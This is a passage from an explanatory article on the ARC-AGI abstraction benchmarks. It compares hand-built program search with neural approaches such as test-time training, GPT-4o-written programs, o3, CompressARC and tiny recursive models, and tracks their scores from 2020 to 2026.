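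This last objection applies even to systems with high scores. The best systems now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that has worked out a task's rule can also use it in closely related problems. If it cannot, a correct output grid is weak evidence of abstraction, whether a network or a program search produced it.

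## What later contests and models showed

Since 2020, neural networks have overtaken hand-built program search on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The table lists the main scores. The first four rows are for the same 100 tasks, and the two scores from May 2025 are both for another set. The systems used enormously different amounts of computing.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
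| May 2020 | Wind's program search | ARC-AGI-1, hidden test set | 20.6% |
| November 2024 | Liukis's program search | ARC-AGI-1, hidden test set | 40% |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects' network | ARC-AGI-1, hidden test set | 53.5% |
| November 2024 | MindsAI's network | ARC-AGI-1, hidden test set | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1, other unpublished tasks | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | Wind's program search | ARC-AGI-2 | 1.6% |
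| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (released version) | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC's network | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% |

### Networks against hand-built search

The record on the 100 hidden tasks rose to about 34% by the end of 2023 and to 55.5% in 2024. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, most of the early progress came from better hand-written operations, while test-time training produced the highest scores of 2024.

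Cole and Osman began with ordinary deep learning. They trained LongT5 on artificial ARC-like tasks, written as text with a digit for the colour of each cell.

The difference comes when the program receives a new task. Suppose the task has three example pairs, A, B and C. The program sets C aside and uses A and B as the examples for a smaller task, whose answer is the output in C. It can also set aside A or B instead. It then makes many versions of these smaller tasks by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples. A task that uses four colours has 6 orderings, 8 rotations and reflections and 5,040 recolourings, which gives up to 241,920 versions.

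The optimiser briefly trains all the network's weights on a sample of these versions. The network then predicts the real test output from A, B and C together, and again from rotated and flipped copies of the task. The program reverses the rotations and flips in those answers and picks the most common one. Voting helps because correct answers are always the same grid, while wrong ones can differ.

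Voting alone raised the network's score on the hidden tasks from 5% to 13%, and adding test-time training raised it to 39%. The network therefore scored well below Wind with its weights frozen, but reached nearly twice Wind's score when test-time training adjusted them. The runs took at most two hours on a single graphics processor.

Cole and Osman also tried a larger network trained on only about a tenth of the practice data. With frozen weights and voting, it scored 18%, better than the first network, but it reached only 26% with test-time training. Extensive practice beforehand seems to have made the first network better at learning from a new task. The comparison is rough because the two networks differed in both size and training.

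MindsAI scored 55.5% with a more heavily trained version of Cole and Osman's system, although they give the figure as 58%. MindsAI did not publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. They adapted a language model with 8 billion weights and preferred answers that stayed the same when they transformed the task.

Liukis's program search reached 40% in the same contest. All three entries had two guesses per test input and Wind had three, so this cannot explain why they beat Wind. They also had twelve hours and a graphics processor, which helps a network far more than a search like Wind's. That allowed about seven minutes per task, twelve times as long as Wind's program took in Witt and colleagues' test. Adding a fifth step to Wind's search would have taken roughly 34 times as long.

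The networks' lead does not seem to come from fitting to the hidden tasks either. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the harder test, reports scores for both kinds of program on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks that the earlier contests had not used. The ARChitects' system solved 56.0% of them and Wind's program solved 17.0%. Wind's score is about four tasks lower than in 2020, but a difference that small could be chance.

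It is less clear that networks beat program search on their own. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best entries using only program search (induction) or only direct prediction of the grid (transduction) scored around 40%. It attributes the highest scores, including the ARChitects', to combining the two. However, its summary of the ARChitects' system mentions no program search, and Cole and Osman describe a system that only predicts grids. The two approaches tended to solve different tasks. According to Cole and Osman, later work found that written programs did better on precise, symbolic tasks and direct prediction did better on more perceptual ones.

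### Programs written by a language model

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) used a general-purpose language model to choose what to try. Neither Wind nor Liukis had used a network for this. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, solved only 9% of the public evaluation tasks when it had to give the answer directly. Greenblatt had it write Python programs instead.

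The prompt gave GPT-4o each task as images and text, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per task, and Greenblatt's code ran them on the example inputs. The code then picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o their actual outputs, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. The final guesses were the three most common test outputs among the programs that reproduced every example.

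The GPT-4o approach solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize later measured 42% on all 400 public tasks and 43% on unpublished tasks. The similar scores suggest that GPT-4o had not simply memorised answers to the public tasks.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs per task, while Wind's search generated about 1.3 million candidates on the easier training tasks. But each of GPT-4o's programs took far more computation, and Greenblatt used over 1,000 times as much per task as earlier entries. Doubling the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. The corrections raised it from 37% to 50%, and Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% without them would have taken 100,000 programs per task.

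Chollet had said that language models were not learning anything when they answered a prompt, because their weights were frozen. Greenblatt replied that three claims could not all be true:

1. Solving about half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on each one.
2. Picking the best of about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while answering a prompt.

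Greenblatt rejects the third claim. If GPT-4o wrote random Python, 6,000 attempts would almost never include the right program. Its attempts must be close to the rule, so the model must have inferred something about the rule from the examples.

The first claim is open to doubt, because Wind's program solved a fifth of the hidden tasks without learning anything from them. Greenblatt acknowledges that brute force might succeed without interesting learning, but thinks this worry applies much less to GPT-4o. A program search like Wind's starts from a short list of useful grid operations, while GPT-4o could use all of Python. Chollet could still say that GPT-4o retrieved programs it had stored in training. Either way, a network with fixed weights greatly narrowed the search, which is the job Chollet had proposed for networks in 2020. A computer still had to run the programs to find out which ones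 worked.

### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reports that a preview version solved 75.7% of the 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training tasks. By ARC Prize's latest estimate, the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per task, while a person would do a task for about $5.

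Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search". He speculated that the model searches through possible chains of reasoning, each a program in ordinary language, until it finds a good one. He suggested that it might work like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores a tree of possible moves and uses a network to judge them.

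Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a simpler description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* quotes him as calling the models "just" large language models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that there was no evidence of a tree search. One language model could write each whole chain, and a vote among the chains could pick the answer.

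The published figures fit Lambert's account. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for 100 tasks with six attempts each, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens for 1,024 attempts per task, again about 56,000 per attempt. The extra computing seems to have gone into more attempts of the same length rather than a deeper search within each one. The figures do not show what happened inside a single attempt.

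Whether written reasoning counts as program search depends mostly on how one defines a program. Chollet pointed out two differences between o3 and what he had proposed. Unlike Greenblatt's Python programs, o3's chains of reasoning cannot be run on the examples to check them, so a model has to judge whether they are right. He also thought that o3 depended on reasoning examples that people had written and labelled. If a program has to be an explicit list of steps that a computer can run, the o3 result is evidence against the claim that program search is necessary.

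The models' behaviour better fits a looser sense of search. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) quote reasoning in which later models propose a rule, find that it fails and try another. The length of the reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. A model can try few alternatives in 96 tokens. Models, like people, may need to try alternatives only when they do not see the rule at once.

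The result is also awkward for Cole and Osman. o3 did better than any system that had adjusted its weights while working on a task, yet its own weights stayed fixed if it was an ordinary language model after training. Apparently, a model could adapt to a new task by writing out a long chain of reasoning as well as through test-time training.

### How small a network can be

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested whether a network could solve these tasks without the enormous scale that the o3 preview might suggest is needed. Their network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights, about one for every 100,000 in the ARChitects' model. It starts from random weights and learns only from the task it has to solve.

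CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the whole task, on the principle that a rule which explains all the grids takes less space than a separate record of each one. The network receives random numbers and turns them into coloured grids. Training adjusts both the network and the distribution of the random numbers to minimise this quantity:

description length ≈ information in the input + errors in the known grids

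The first term measures how far the input has to depart from pure noise (formally, a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the second measures how poorly the network predicts the known colours. The error term excludes the missing test output, which the network fills in based on its description of the other grids.

In one task, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre: red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had only copied the dividing lines, but by step 350 it coloured the side boxes correctly. Liao and Gu examined the trained input and found that 14 of its 18 parts had lost all their information. The remaining parts included the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions.

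This is unusually direct evidence that a network can form an abstraction from a few examples, because the table is the rule in compact form. But Liao and Gu had designed the input with a place for information that links colours to directions. They also call the run lucky, because when they repeated it, the network sometimes lost a part it needed, and then usually failed.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of computing per task. A more standard network that also trained only on each task's examples solved 0.75%. Much of the difference therefore comes from CompressARC's design, which Liao and Gu describe as heavily engineered. They supplied priors by hand, as Wind did with his functions. The network treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike by default, and has built-in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell.

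Wind's program solved 40% of the same tasks with three guesses, but perhaps only 20% of those Wind had not worked through. CompressARC may therefore be roughly as good as Wind's program on unfamiliar tasks, although it would probably score lower on the hidden tasks, which seem to be harder. CompressARC takes 20 minutes per task, so 100 tasks would take 33 hours, and the 2024 contest allowed only twelve.

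Several of its main ideas are older than the 2020 contest. The minimum description length principle dates from 1978, and networks that treat rotations alike date from 2016. The networks therefore failed in 2020 partly because data was scarce and partly because nobody had yet found a design that could learn so much from three examples.

The Tiny Recursive Model is larger, with 7 million weights, but still tiny compared with a language model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. During training, it receives a correction after every round, so it learns to improve a bad draft as well as to produce a good one.

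The corrections may matter more than the repeated updates. In an independent analysis of a similar, earlier model, cited by Jolicoeur-Martineau, corrections doubled accuracy from 19% to 39%, while two-level updating added only about three points. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the updates help the newer design much more.

A small network may still need a lot of training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes the heavy use of altered copies of the tasks. Ronan McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, explains that these models train from scratch on the competition tasks instead of first learning from a large collection of text or similar puzzles. The organisers count this as training at test time. These results show that small networks can solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but they also support Cole and Osman's point that such networks should keep learning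 when given a new task.

### Tests that resist brute force

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because brute-force search had solved so many ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It uses the same coloured grids, but the rules have more parts that depend on one another. In one task, the solver has to stack shapes on the left or right, depending on the colour of their outlines. In another, the solver has to colour each shape according to its number of holes, using a key made of rectangles with holes. Others require placing objects one by one, with each position depending on the last. A search that stops after four operations has little chance on such tasks.

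The organisers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two solved. They also removed tasks when a single program seemed likely to solve two of them. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human solving time at about 300 seconds, ten times as long as for ARC-AGI-1.

Wind's program scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks out of 120. The ARChitects' system fell from 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.5%, and the released version of o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. As of May 2025, both brute force and neural networks had failed the test, so it could not show which was better at abstraction.

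Neural networks then moved clearly ahead, taking the top three places in the 2025 contest. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% using test-time training and large numbers of artificial tasks. Its program ran without internet access, had twelve hours for 240 tasks, and cost about $0.20 per task. Outside the contest, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Software from the company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, by having the model check and revise its answers.

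By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Eighteen months earlier, o3 had scored 3.0%. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural networks can solve only tasks similar to their training data, since the organisers had tried to make every task new.

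Still, the ARC format was no longer new to models. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta, the colours they stand for in ARC, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and that this probably helps with tasks that resemble the public ones, but they could not say how much. Training on thousands of similar tasks could make the rule of an unpublished task much easier to find, though knowing the colour code alone would not reveal it. Such training would count as experience under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

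Melanie Mitchell, one of the creators of ConceptARC, questioned whether the o3 preview could handle variations of the tasks it had solved, or the same concepts outside ARC. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she recalls a network that had become very good at the video game Breakout, in which the player hits a ball with a paddle, but played far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had learned which action went with which picture without learning what a paddle was. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 does not show that a model can handle such variations or use the concepts elsewhere, though the benchmark's unfamiliar combinations of rules make narrow tricks less likely to work.

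ARC-AGI-3 departs further from the earlier tests by replacing the example pairs with interactive environments, in which the solver has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The scoring is designed to compare how many actions people and AI systems need. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The standard score is safer for comparing it with other models, because an adapted setup can include help from the people who wrote it. The 70.3% score is also strong evidence that a system built on neural networks can work out unfamiliar rules without a hand-written library of operations like Wind's.
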